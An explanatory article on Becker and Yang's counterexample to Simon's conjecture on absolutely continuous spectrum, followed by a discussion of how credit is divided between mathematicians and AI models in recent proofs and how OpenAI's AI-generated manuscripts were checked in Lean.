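A stronger lens focuses the wave more tightly, which reduces the barrier's contribution to the total but increases the lens's. The lens's contribution tends to zero only if A grows more slowly than R^(1−σ), and the barrier's only if A grows faster than R^(2σ). Both conditions can hold only if 2σ < 1 − σ, which means σ < 1/3. As σ approaches 1/3, both bounds approach R^(2/3). Becker and Yang choose R = A^(3/2), which makes A equal to R^(2/3) and satisfies both conditions for every σ < 1/3.

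For potentials of the form (1+|x|)^(−β), the stricter condition requires β > (1+σ)/2, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as σ goes from 0 to 1/3. Simon's conjecture therefore still fails under noticeably stronger conditions of the same type, and not merely because he chose the borderline exponent.

But it cannot fail in this way for every σ. Denisov's survey includes a theorem he proved with S. Kupin about potentials that are continuous, bounded and never negative, as Becker and Yang's are. If the weighted integral of V, rather than V², is finite, absolutely continuous spectrum is present at all positive energies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is finite whenever the condition on V² holds with σ above 1. For potentials that are never negative, the value of σ above which no such counterexample exists therefore lies between 1/3 and 1.

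The same theorem helps show that each lens contributes little because V is squared. The lens's height is tiny, and its square is far smaller. In the integral of V itself, each lens would contribute roughly A^(1/16) log A, which grows from ring to ring. The barriers' contribution would remain small enough whether or not V is squared.

### Why the line has no such trick

On a line, a wave can only go forwards or back, so it meets the full height of everything in its path. No potential can steer it away from a gap and towards a wall. The identity behind the Deift–Killip theorem turns this into a lower bound on how much potential is needed to reflect the wave, whatever the potential's shape.

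A radial potential in the plane has the same limitation. It cannot push a wave sideways, and every barrier has to be a complete ring.

The Deift–Killip result also extends to any fixed, finite number of coupled channels, so it would still apply to a construction that used the same 1,334 channels in every ring. In Becker and Yang's potential, the number of channels and the precision with which each lens focuses the wave both grow without limit.

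In the counterexample, V varies with direction far more than Perelman's theorem allows. The theorem requires the derivative of V with respect to direction to decay slightly faster than r^(−1/2). At the outer edge of the lens in the example, r^(−1/2) is about 0.0007, while the derivative reaches about 900. The lens becomes weaker in later rings, but the derivative grows because the valleys narrow faster than the lens's height falls.

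## Why no travelling waves survive

Each of the infinitely many rings lets a little of the wave through, so Becker and Yang have to prove that the leaks never add up to a wave that travels to infinity. They first take a single ring and, for any source inside it, construct a wave that satisfies the right equation almost exactly and is zero everywhere beyond the ring. They then use these nearly exact solutions to work out what type of spectrum the whole operator has.

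In the equation (H − μ)u = f, the source f lies inside the disk of radius b and produces a steady wave u at constant energy μ. In an empty plane, the amplitude of u falls only as 1/√r, which is too slow for u to be square-integrable.

### Through the lens

Becker and Yang split the wave from the source into components e^(imθ) and follow each one separately, up to a value of |m| comparable to b. They drop the components with larger |m| because these become exponentially small long before the wave reaches the lens.

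Across one channel, write φ = Mθ. When the lens has strength a, the sideways motion has the operator

K = −d²/dφ² + 2a tanh²(√a φ),

in units of M²/r². A short factorisation gives the gap above its lowest state. Let D = d/dφ + √a tanh(√a φ), and let D* be its adjoint. Then

D\*D = K − a and DD\* = −d²/dφ² + a.

D sends sech(√a φ) to zero, so a is an eigenvalue of K. Apart from zero, D\*D and DD\* have the same spectrum, and DD\* has no spectrum below a, so the rest of K's spectrum lies at 2a or above.

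This calculation treats the channel as an infinite line. On the circle, the second eigenvalue may be lower than 2a by a bounded amount, while for large a the lowest eigenvalue changes only by an exponentially small amount. In the component e^(imθ), neighbouring channels also have a small phase difference of 2πm/M, but M is so much larger than b that this cannot close the gap between the two eigenvalues. The gap is at least a constant times 1 + a throughout the lens.

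As the valley narrows, the wave's profile lags behind the lowest state by an amount that depends on the rate of narrowing divided by the gap. Over the whole lens, this gives an error of order ε log A, where ε = R√μ/M². Becker and Yang compute the remaining error, solve for a correction that cancels most of it, and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by roughly a factor of ε log A.

For σ = 0 that factor is only about A^(−1/16) log A, so the proof needs many rounds. If the final error must be below R^(−15) and the energies the construction misses may have a total length of about R^(−2), the paper's condition requires more than 1,056 rounds. The proof handles them all at once by induction, and the number of rounds does not affect the potential.

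### Inside the barrier

Beyond r = 2R the lens stays at full strength through the barrier, so the profile across the channel stops changing. Only the radial motion is left. With x = r − 2R, it obeys

−w″ + q(x)w = μw

up to a tiny correction, where q is the height of the barrier. Becker and Yang need a solution w that decays as x increases.

At energies up to 2, a wall of height 3 provides one. At higher energies, the layered stacks do. These stacks are periodic potentials, so they have spectral gaps, which are ranges of energy where every solution is a combination of two others, one that shrinks by a fixed factor each period and one that grows by the same factor.

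In the simplest example, each period consists of two of the quarter-wavelength layers, one of height 0 and one of height 1. For an energy ν above 1, let k₀ = √ν and k₁ = √(ν − 1), so that the layers are π/(2k₀) and π/(2k₁) thick. Over the lower layer, (u, u′) becomes (u′/k₀, −k₀u). The higher layer does the same with k₁ in place of k₀. A full period therefore turns

(u, u′) into (−(k₀/k₁)u, −(k₁/k₀)u′).

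A wave that enters the stack with u = 0 shrinks by the factor k₁/k₀ = √(1 − 1/ν) in every period, and one that enters with u′ = 0 grows by the inverse factor.

A stack designed for ν = 4 also has a shrinking solution at nearby energies, from about 3.7 to 4.3. Such gaps stay about 0.6 wide at high energies, so covering every energy up to 100 takes at least about 150 stacks.

For a given μ, Becker and Yang choose the solution that decays in the matching stack and trace it back through the earlier stacks to the end of the lens. Each stack is several times longer than the one before it, so the decay in the matching stack outweighs any growth in the earlier ones. Halfway along the matching stack, the wave's size is at most about e^(−cd) for some positive constant c, where d is the thickness of the barrier. There they bring it smoothly down to zero, so it fails to satisfy the equation only over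 a short stretch where it is already tiny.

### Joining the pieces

The ring now acts as a mirror. An outgoing wave with angular number m comes back with the same amplitude and a phase factor ρ, where |ρ| = 1. It crosses the disk and heads outwards again with a further phase factor j. If the source emits an outgoing wave of amplitude s, the total outgoing amplitude τ has to satisfy

τ = s + jρτ, and so τ = s/(1 − jρ).

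When jρ is close to 1, successive trips reinforce each other, as in a resonating cavity, and τ becomes very large. So do the small errors from the lens and barrier. Becker and Yang show that this can happen only near the eigenvalues of a related problem, in which the wave is confined to the disk of radius 3R and vanishes at its edge. That problem has at most a constant times R² eigenvalues in the relevant range. Becker and Yang discard every energy within R^(−4) of an eigenvalue, which removes a total length of at most a constant times R^(−2). At the remaining energies, τ is at most a fixed power of R times the size of the source, and enough rounds of correction in the lens offset that factor.

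So for every ring far enough out, they get a nearly exact solution for every source in the disk and every energy from R^(−1/4) to E outside the bad set. The solution vanishes beyond r = 9R/4, and its error is smaller than any power of R they choose, provided the ring is far enough out for that power. Some bad energies are unavoidable, because the operator turns out to have eigenvalues and no estimate of this kind can hold at an eigenvalue.

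### From single rings to the whole plane

The earlier rings all lie inside the disk of radius b, so their effect on the wave counts as an additional source there and needs no separate treatment.

The operator that turns a source f into the wave u is the resolvent, (H − z)^(−1). For z = E + iη with η > 0, it always exists and its norm is at most 1/η. A positive η acts like slight absorption, which makes the wave die away with distance. Its behaviour as η tends to zero reveals the type of spectrum, because for any wave φ with spectral measure μ_φ,

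‖(H − E − iη)^(−1)φ‖² = ∫ dμ_φ(λ) / ((λ − E)² + η²).

If μ_φ has a positive density at E, the right-hand side grows like that density times π/η. So if the right-hand side stays bounded, the density at E must be zero.

Becker and Yang's Proposition 2.1 converts the solutions for single rings into such a bound. For almost every energy E in a given interval,

(H − E − iη)^(−1)(1+|x|²)^(−Q/2)

has a norm that stays bounded as η tends to zero. The second factor restricts the sources to ones that fade quickly with distance. The proposition has four parameters besides the dimension d:

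- p describes how fast the rings spread out, with R_(n+1) at most a constant times R_n^p
- α bounds the response inside the nth ring by R_n^α
- β gives the error R_n^(−β) of the nearly exact solutions
- Q says how quickly the sources fade

It requires α > d, β + 1 > (p+2)α and Q > p²α. In the plane, R_(n+1) is about 27R_n³, so p = 3. Becker and Yang take α = 3, which means that β has to exceed 14 and Q has to exceed 27. (With α = 2.1, the limits would be 9.5 and 18.9.)

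A rough count shows why conditions of this kind arise. A region of radius R holds about R^d independent waves below a given energy. The response to a source inside the region can exceed R^α only at energies within about R^(−α) of the energy of one of these waves. The energies where this can happen form a set of total length about R^(d−α). If α > d, the sum of these lengths over all the rings is finite, so almost every energy belongs to only finitely many of the sets.

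The exponent β has to be large because the next ring can amplify the error from ring n by R_(n+1)^α, or about R_n^(pα). This alone requires β > pα, and the actual condition is somewhat stricter. Q has to be larger still because the source between rings n − 1 and n is at most about R_(n−1)^(−Q), and ring n + 1 can amplify it by R_(n+1)^α, or about R_(n−1)^(p²α).

This bound is enough to disprove Simon's conjecture. Quickly fading sources can approximate any wave, and their spectral measures have zero density at almost every energy, so the potential made of rings has no absolutely continuous spectrum. *Spectral Localization by Gaussian Random Potentials in Multi-Dimensional Continuous Space* (Fischer, Leschke and Müller, 2000) makes the same deduction for a class of random potentials.

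### Spectral averaging

The bound confines all of the spectral measure at positive energies to the exceptional energies, which have total length zero. These energies could still carry singular continuous spectrum as well as eigenvalues. To exclude singular continuous spectrum, Becker and Yang add the small potential t(1+|x|²)^(−Q) and let t vary.

Barry Simon himself helped to develop this method, in work with Thomas Wolff. The simplest case changes an operator A only through a single state φ, a wave of total probability one from which A generates the whole space. Let A_t = A + tP, where P projects onto φ, and let μ_t be the spectral measure of φ for A_t. Gordon and Safronov (2019) derive the Simon–Wolff theorem from the averaging formula

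∫ μ_t(S) dt = length of S,

which holds for every reasonable set S of energies. If the system has only one state, with energy 0, then A_t has the single energy t. As t increases, this energy sweeps along the line at a constant speed and spends no time in a set of length zero. With more states, each eigenvalue moves at a speed equal to its weight in μ_t. A heavy eigenvalue passes quickly and a light one slowly, so the total comes out the same.

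Now let S be the set of exceptional energies for A, those at which ∫ dμ₀(λ)/(λ − E)² is infinite. If S has length zero, then μ_t(S) = 0 for almost every t, so changing t moves the spectral measure off the exceptional set. At any other energy E, the wave u = (A − E)^(−1)φ is square-integrable, and

(A_t − E)u = (1 + t⟨φ, u⟩)φ.

The right-hand side is zero when ⟨φ, u⟩ = −1/t, which makes E an eigenvalue of A_t. By a standard result, any singular part of μ_t outside S is concentrated on these energies. Since they are eigenvalues, no singular continuous spectrum remains.

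The term that Becker and Yang add acts on the whole plane instead of on a single state, so they need a more general theorem by Jean-Michel Combes and Peter Hislop. In the version that Fischer, Leschke and Müller quote, an operator h₀ + th₁ has only pure point spectrum in an interval J for almost every t, with finitely many independent waves at each eigenvalue, under three conditions:

- (h₀ − E − iη)^(−1)h₁^(1/2) stays bounded as η tends to zero, for almost every E in J.
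- The waves of the form h₁^(1/2)ψ can approximate every square-integrable wave.
- The operator h₁^(1/2)(h₀ − E − iη)^(−1)h₁^(1/2) is compact, which means that matrices of finite size can approximate it as closely as desired.

Here h₁ is multiplication by (1+|x|²)^(−Q). Its square root is the factor in Proposition 2.1, so the first condition is the bound from the rings. The second holds because h₁ is positive everywhere, and the third because h₁ tends to zero at infinity.

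The added potential can be very small. With Q = 28, it is below 4t × 10⁻⁹ at distance 1 from the origin, far inside the first ring. Almost every positive t works, so some arbitrarily small values do. But the theorem does not give a specific t that works, and Becker and Yang prove that a suitable potential exists without writing down its last coefficient.

### Every positive energy

Each ring works only for energies between R^(−1/4) and its own ceiling, so the first few rings may not work for energies between 1/2 and 2, for example. Becker and Yang count the whole interval as bad for those rings, which is harmless because only the rings far out matter. They repeat this for the intervals from 1/j to j, for j = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each interval rules out a set of values of t with length zero. Together these countably many sets still have length zero, so a single t works at every positive energy.

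H has no negative energies because V is never negative. Zero is not an eigenvalue either, because if Hu = 0, then ∫|∇u|² + ∫V|u|² = 0, which forces u to be zero.

The allowed energies still fill the half-line [0, ∞), as they do for a free particle. The disk of radius R_n centred at distance 5R_n from the origin touches no ring. A plane wave of any energy, cut off smoothly inside this disk, almost satisfies Hψ = Eψ, and the error shrinks as n grows. Since the spectrum consists of eigenvalues and their limits, the eigenvalues are dense among the positive energies.

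A particle in this potential can cross vast empty regions as if it were free, but it never escapes permanently. For any starting state and any small probability, there is a disk large enough that the chance of finding the particle outside it never exceeds that probability at any time.

### Three dimensions and higher

For three dimensions, Becker and Yang continue the planar rings along a third axis z, which turns them into infinitely long cylindrical shells. The shells are affordable because the weight in Simon's condition falls with distance along the axis too. At a distance s from the axis,

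∫ dz / (s² + z²) = π/s,

so with σ = 0 the three-dimensional integral is exactly π times the planar one.

The shells stop a wave from moving away from the axis but not from escaping along it. Becker and Yang close the cylinders with pairs of disks, layered like the planar barriers. For a source in a ball of radius b, they use a shell of radius S, between b¹⁰ and a constant times b³⁰, and place the disks at z = ±Z, where Z = b⁴⁰. The disks are so far away that they cover only a fraction of about (S/Z)² of the sphere, which is at most a constant times Z^(−1/2). Even with a thickness of (log Z)², their contribution to Simon's integral tends to zero. The disks need no lens because the shell already keeps the wave close to the axis.

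Low energies need a separate argument. The total energy is the sum of a part for motion along the axis and a part for motion across it. In the expansion of the wave, the part across the axis can be close to zero or even negative, however high the total is. The planar estimates for a ring of radius S work only down to energies of S^(−1/4). Below that, Becker and Yang use the ring two places further in, whose radius is about S^(1/9). At very low energies, the lens of that ring confines the wave without the barrier, because the wave has too little energy to enter the narrow valleys. This works up to a small multiple of S^(−2/9), which is above S^(−1/4) once S is large, so the two methods together cover all energies.

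Proposition 2.1 then applies again with much larger exponents. The distances now grow as a 40th power, so p = 40. With α = 7/2, β = 150 and Q = 6000, the requirements become 151 > 147 and 6000 > 5600.

Dimensions four and above need no new construction. In four dimensions, a point is a pair (x, y) of points in the plane, and the potential is V(x) + V(y). If ψ and χ are eigenfunctions for the planar potential with energies E and F, then ψ(x)χ(y) is an eigenfunction with energy E + F. Every wave in four dimensions can be built from these products, so the spectrum is again pure point. In seven dimensions, the potential is the sum of one three-dimensional potential and two planar ones.

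The same shortcut fails in three dimensions. A nonzero potential that depends only on z makes Simon's integral infinite, because ∫ d²x/(|x|² + z²) over the plane diverges.

### What remains open

The theorem refutes Simon's conjecture in every dimension from two upwards, and MathWorld now lists the counterexample under Problem 8.

Simon's easier version, which assumes |V(x)| is at most C(1+|x|)^(−β) for some β between 1/2 and 1, is still open. The barriers violate any such bound because they all reach height 3. The lenses violate it too, since for σ = 0 their greatest height shrinks only like R^(−7/24), which is slower than R^(−1/2).

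Making the barriers lower and thicker would not help. Within a channel, the barrier acts like a potential on a line, so the identity behind the Deift–Killip theorem applies. It implies that a barrier letting through only a millionth of the wave at every k between 1 and 2 must have an integral of V² of at least 82 along the channel. Simon's condition averages over all directions, so it permits this along a few narrow channels. A pointwise bound applies in every direction. If |V| is at most r^(−0.6), for example, the integral of V² along any ray beyond r = 1,000,000 is at most 0.32. A counterexample with this kind of decay would have to stop waves in some way other than reflecting them head-on.

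Focusing may also be harder under a pointwise bound. In his 2012 survey, Denisov studied, for β between 1/2 and 1, a simplified equation for how a wave's angular profile changes with distance. He thought it plausible that, at typical energies, the wave stays spread out, so that every set of directions of a given size receives at least a certain share of it. The lenses send almost all of the wave into a tiny fraction of the directions, but they are too strong to be counterexamples to his guess.

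Denisov had already proved a positive result in three dimensions at the upper end of the range. Let v(r) be the largest value of |V| at distance r. If V is bounded and ∫ r v(r)² dr converges at large r, then −Δ + λV has absolutely continuous spectrum throughout the positive energies for almost every λ. This result covers β above 1 and even potentials of size 1/(r log r), but not potentials of size r^(−0.9), because the integral diverges.

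## What ChatGPT did and what the two authors did

Becker and Yang's theorem is much stronger than they needed to disprove Simon's conjecture. A potential that met his condition and left no travelling waves with energies between, say, 1 and 2 would have been enough. Becker and Yang started with a weaker result of this kind and reached the full theorem in stages. They describe the stages in their two-paragraph AI disclosure and credit ChatGPT with more of the work in the later stages than in the first.

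### From a list of problems to a theorem

The authors chose the problem themselves, after noticing that it was one of the few on Simon's list that OpenAI had left untouched. They do not say whether OpenAI's model had tried it and failed. If they meant the OpenAI release of 6 October, they posted their preprint about two and a half weeks after becoming interested in the problem again.

It was also the two authors who suspected that the conjecture was false, so they looked for a counterexample. The first one, which they developed "in discussions with ChatGPT", was a potential with no absolutely continuous spectrum in a bounded interval of energies. The argument was quite different from the published one and used an iteration to show that the spectral measures were concentrated on smaller and smaller sets of energies. This contradicted Simon's conjecture but left open whether singular continuous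 spectrum or eigenvalues had replaced the travelling waves.

Becker and Yang then made a second conjecture, that under Simon's condition every positive energy might still belong to the absolutely continuous or the singular continuous spectrum. If so, part of Simon's idea would have been right, because some waves would not have been trapped.

This guess was wrong. When the authors asked ChatGPT, it showed that otherwise the same potential, with intricately adjusted parameters, could produce point spectrum in a bounded interval. Its argument already included spectral averaging and worked much like the final proof. ChatGPT then adjusted the parameters further and extended the result to the full spectrum, "very much to our surprise", the authors wrote.

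They thoroughly rewrote the argument and the manuscript, and used ChatGPT again to help edit the final version.

### Who did which part

| Part of the work | Who did it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | The authors | Whether OpenAI had already tried it |
| Guess that the conjecture is false | The authors | – |
| First potential, with no travelling waves in a bounded interval | The authors and ChatGPT together | Who had which idea |
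| Question whether some continuous spectrum always remains | The authors, who expected the answer yes | How they worded it for ChatGPT |
| Proof that the answer is no, in a bounded interval | ChatGPT | How much guidance it had |
| Extension to all positive energies | ChatGPT | How complete its proof was |
| Three and more dimensions | Not stated | Everything |
| Exposition | The authors, with editing help from ChatGPT | How much of the proof they changed |
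| Responsibility for the mathematics | The authors | – |

The authors describe the step that first refuted Simon's conjecture as joint work, so "ChatGPT solved Simon's conjecture" is a poor summary of this table. That step probably also produced the basic design of the potential, since they say that ChatGPT later adjusted the parameters without changing the potential. They credit ChatGPT alone with the stronger result, that no continuous spectrum need remain. It is fair to say that ChatGPT proved this after the two mathematicians asked it the right question, expecting the opposite answer.

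The research group Epoch AI has faced similar decisions about credit. Its *FrontierMath* includes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, and labels show who solved each one. Until 16 September 2026, a solution counted as AI only if the system had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as human. Epoch AI then added the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Simon's conjecture would be a poor fit for the collection, because a computer program must be able to check every solution, but the new label describes the Becker–Yang theorem well. For analyses that allow only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting such cases as AI solutions. By that convention "ChatGPT solved" is acceptable in a tally, though it describes the work poorly.

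### What the conversations would add

Becker and Yang do not include their prompts or ChatGPT's answers in the disclosure, and they do not name the model they used. Anyone can check the proof without this information, but it would help to settle how to divide the credit between ChatGPT and the two authors.

Most usefully, the prompts would show who first suggested bending the waves into channels. A mathematician who types "could a weak potential focus the wave before it reaches the barrier?" has supplied the central idea, even if the model then does all the calculations. The prompts would also show whether the authors had mentioned spectral averaging, a standard tool in their field, before ChatGPT used it. The conversations would show how many attempts failed and who noticed the mistakes. "Thoroughly rewrote" could mean that the authors made a correct proof easier to read, or that they had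 to repair it.

Even complete records might not settle who did what. In August 2026 Epoch AI had to decide how to label a solution to a long-standing question about the Mathieu group M23, a group of symmetries. One of the solvers said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. Another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. At the time, Epoch AI labelled the problem as solved by humans.

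Disclosures also differ in what they cover. In *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, a number theory paper dated 27 October, Lemley and Chew (2026) name six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that the models sometimes proposed key arguments or generated candidate proofs, but they do not say which ones. Becker and Yang leave out the model's name but give the order of events, including a wrong guess of their own. Their account is therefore more useful for dividing the credit, although it is only their own summary.

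### A proof from one prompt

OpenAI published the full prompt for its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal splits off part of the graph. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles in which each edge appears exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces, for example, form such a collection for the graph made of the cube's corners and edges.

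OpenAI is the only author of the three-page paper *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*. The company attributes the proof entirely to its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to Codex, its coding tool.

By a standard reduction, it is enough to consider graphs in which three edges meet at every point. In the 1970s Kilpatrick and Jaeger had independently shown that one can label each edge of such a graph with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the labels at each point add up to zero. (One adds the strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.) The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings. At a point where the labels are x, y and x + y, one chooses any string t and gives the three edges the pairs

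{t, t + x}, {t + x, t + x + y} and {t, t + x + y}.

Every string now appears on two of these edges or on none. If the same holds at every point, the edges that carry a given string form closed loops, and each edge lies on exactly two loops because it carries two strings.

The two ends of an edge may give it different pairs. Choosing t at every point so that the ends agree means solving a system of linear equations. The system has a solution whenever a certain count of edges is even, and it is always even because it includes each edge twice, once from each end.

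There are eight strings of three bits, so the proof produces at most eight sets of edges. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* wrongly described these as "no more than eight well-chosen loops". One set can contain many separate loops, and ten points that are all joined to one another need at least nine loops.

The prompt contained no mathematical idea for the proof, but people still decided much of how the model would work. OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* states the problem precisely and tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. The model could use up to 64 agents at once and had to keep some of them from learning which approach was currently the favourite. Other agents had to attack every candidate proof and look for particular errors, such as a reduction that creates a bridge or an argument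 that implicitly assumes the conjecture. The prompt also told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, though it needed just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

"The model solved it" is a fair description, since nobody guided the work between the prompt and the proof. But the instruction to assume that a proof existed helped only because the conjecture was true. Simon had also worded his Problem 8 as a request for a proof, and there the same instruction would have led a model to search for a proof that does not exist. Becker and Yang's doubt was therefore a contribution, even though they had no proof when they formed it.

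Mathematicians then did much of the explaining. Geelen (2026) wrote *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* to clarify the argument to himself and offered the notes to anyone who found them easier to read. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) replaces one piece of linear algebra with a more elementary one so that advanced undergraduates can follow the proof. Oum used GPT-5.6 for parts of the revision. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, The Decoder reported. The problem is also older than most of the press reported. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter by the graph theorist Bill Tutte as evidence that it is at least 80 years old, not 50.

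### An amateur's prompt and eight authors

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem, number 1196, from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. Price did not know the problem's history. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," he said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

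The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in the set gives a total of about 1.64 for the primes, and no primitive set has a larger total. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.4.

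GPT-5.4 Pro's method leads to a random walk through the divisors of a number. For example, the walk moves from 12 to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 (about 44%), and to 6 or 3 with probability log 2/log 12 each (about 28%). Each number on the walk divides the one before it, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. Its probabilities of landing on each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1, and a suitable choice of starting points then gives the conjectured bound. Earlier work had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor. Terence Tao said that the people who looked at the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

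Price could not judge the answer, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman said that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao shortened it.

The resulting paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), has eight authors, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. It states that an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof, and it links to a public copy of that proof. The paper divides the credit theorem by theorem. For its new proof of an older Erdős conjecture, for instance, it lists the chain of divisors and two lemmas as the main human contributions. The human authors say they generated and reviewed all the final proofs, using the AI's versions as starting points where appropriate.

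The decisive idea for problem 1196 came from the model, as anyone can check in the transcript. Price asked the question and passed the answer on. Becker and Yang did more between the first prompt and the last. After the first construction, they knew which kinds of spectrum it had left open and based their next question on that. They could also judge the answer themselves.

### A first proof built on unpublished ideas

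In November 2026 four specialists proved a conjecture by Yoshiyuki Kitaoka. It builds on Joseph-Louis Lagrange's 1770 theorem that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares. Three squares are not enough, and neither is any other positive expression of the same type in three variables. But three variables can be enough in some larger number systems, such as the one obtained by adding √5 to the fractions. In the early 1990s Kitaoka conjectured that only finitely many such systems exist if the expression's mixed terms (such as xy) must have even coefficients. *Kitaoka's conjecture on universal quadratic forms is true* (Kala, Kominers and colleagues, 2026) proves that there are exactly three, which come from √2, √3 and √5.

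They produced the first proof and draft with Claude's help, "building on unpublished ideas of the authors", and then explored refinements with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They also thank Mira Dot of OpenAI for research assistance, particularly with a step that uses determinants.

Kala and Yatsyna, two of the four, had worked on the conjecture for years. They had proved that for each fixed degree, a measure of a number system's size, only finitely many systems qualify. Claude therefore had much more to start from than the statement of the problem. Nobody outside the group can tell how close its unpublished ideas already were to a proof, and Kala and colleagues do not say which steps Claude added. The claim that Claude solved Kitaoka's conjecture would be harder to defend than the claim that ChatGPT solved Simon's, because Becker and Yang at least name two steps that ChatGPT took by itself.

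## How OpenAI produced and checked its 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had let up to 64 agents work on the cycle double cover conjecture. Most results in the October release came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's average was three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. If it counted one result per problem, that adds up to about 1,100 hours for all 372 problems, the equivalent of one Pro session running for 46 days.

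### From 4,000 problems to 372 families

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company sorted the results into 372 numbered families, with about two manuscripts in each, so roughly one problem in eleven led to a published result. In theoretical computer science, for example, *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 73 papers in 40 families. Some manuscripts are nearly 200 pages long. Every manuscript names OpenAI, rather than a person, as the author, as Liu (2026) notes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

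OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and one manuscript has the date 18 September in its file name, only three weeks later. Another, on building quantum operations with the help of a classical oracle, is dated 5 October, the day before the release, which left no time for the usual refereeing.

The low success rate makes checking more important. Suppose the model could not solve 3,600 of the problems but produced a convincing, flawed proof for 2% of those. About 70 of the collection's 372 results would then be false.

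OpenAI took advice on the release from a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The advisers described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI also published rules for revising and citing the manuscripts, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

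### How many results have a Lean proof

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post of 12 November on a blog about Lean, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%, or about 325 of the 722. It also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, equal to 40% of 722. The theorem count is lower presumably because several papers in a family can share a theorem. OpenAI also promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the share changes over time. Percentages that differ by a few points can therefore all be right.

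Some of this code does not prove its paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not even state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete.

Paper 194, for instance, is about a conjecture that Christer Lech made in 1960 about multiplicity, a whole number that measures how irregular a curve or other shape is at a point. The multiplicity is 1 at a smooth point and 2 at the sharp tip of the curve y² = x³. Lech conjectured that a flat extension, a well-behaved way of enlarging the algebra that describes the point, cannot lower the multiplicity. The claimed proof covers the conjecture in full generality, but the accompanying Lean code proves only the manuscript's Corollary 5.4. A user of the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), suspects a similar gap in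 the code for the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates geometric shapes to algebraic structures.

This leaves about 250 theorems whose Lean code at least states the main result. The share may be higher for famous problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 prominent families and, as of 11 October, labelled 19 as having their main result in Lean, two of them after a partial inspection.

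### What Lean checks: the Unique Games manuscript

The manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture, family 102, has a Lean proof. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k labels and each constraint links two variables. For any label of one variable, exactly one label of the other satisfies the constraint. The equation x − y = 3 modulo 10 is such a constraint with ten labels.

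It is easy to find out whether some labelling satisfies every constraint. One picks a label for one variable and follows the constraints to all the variables connected to it. If this leads to a contradiction, one tries the next label. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few constraints may fail. For every ε > 0, according to the conjecture, there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish between two kinds of puzzle:

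- those in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints
- those in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture also implies limits on approximation. For example, the Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A well-known algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

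OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and Lean checked the proof, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that the formal statement is true. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture. A proof that a problem is NP-hard gives a fast procedure, called a reduction, that turns every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. If the Lean definition did not require the reduction to be fast, the theorem would be trivial, because the reduction could solve the original problem by brute force and then output one of two instances prepared in advance, depending on the answer. Lean would accept that proof, but it would have no bearing on Khot's question.

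Other slips do less harm, because they make the statement false and so impossible to prove. One would be to require a single k that works for every ε. With k labels, a random labelling satisfies a fraction 1/k of the constraints on average, so some labelling always does at least that well. If ε is smaller than 1/k, there are no puzzles of the second kind, so there is nothing to distinguish. Xena gives a similar example, a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that requires a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

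Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. Lean has a standard library, Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked, but it lacks many concepts used in current research. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

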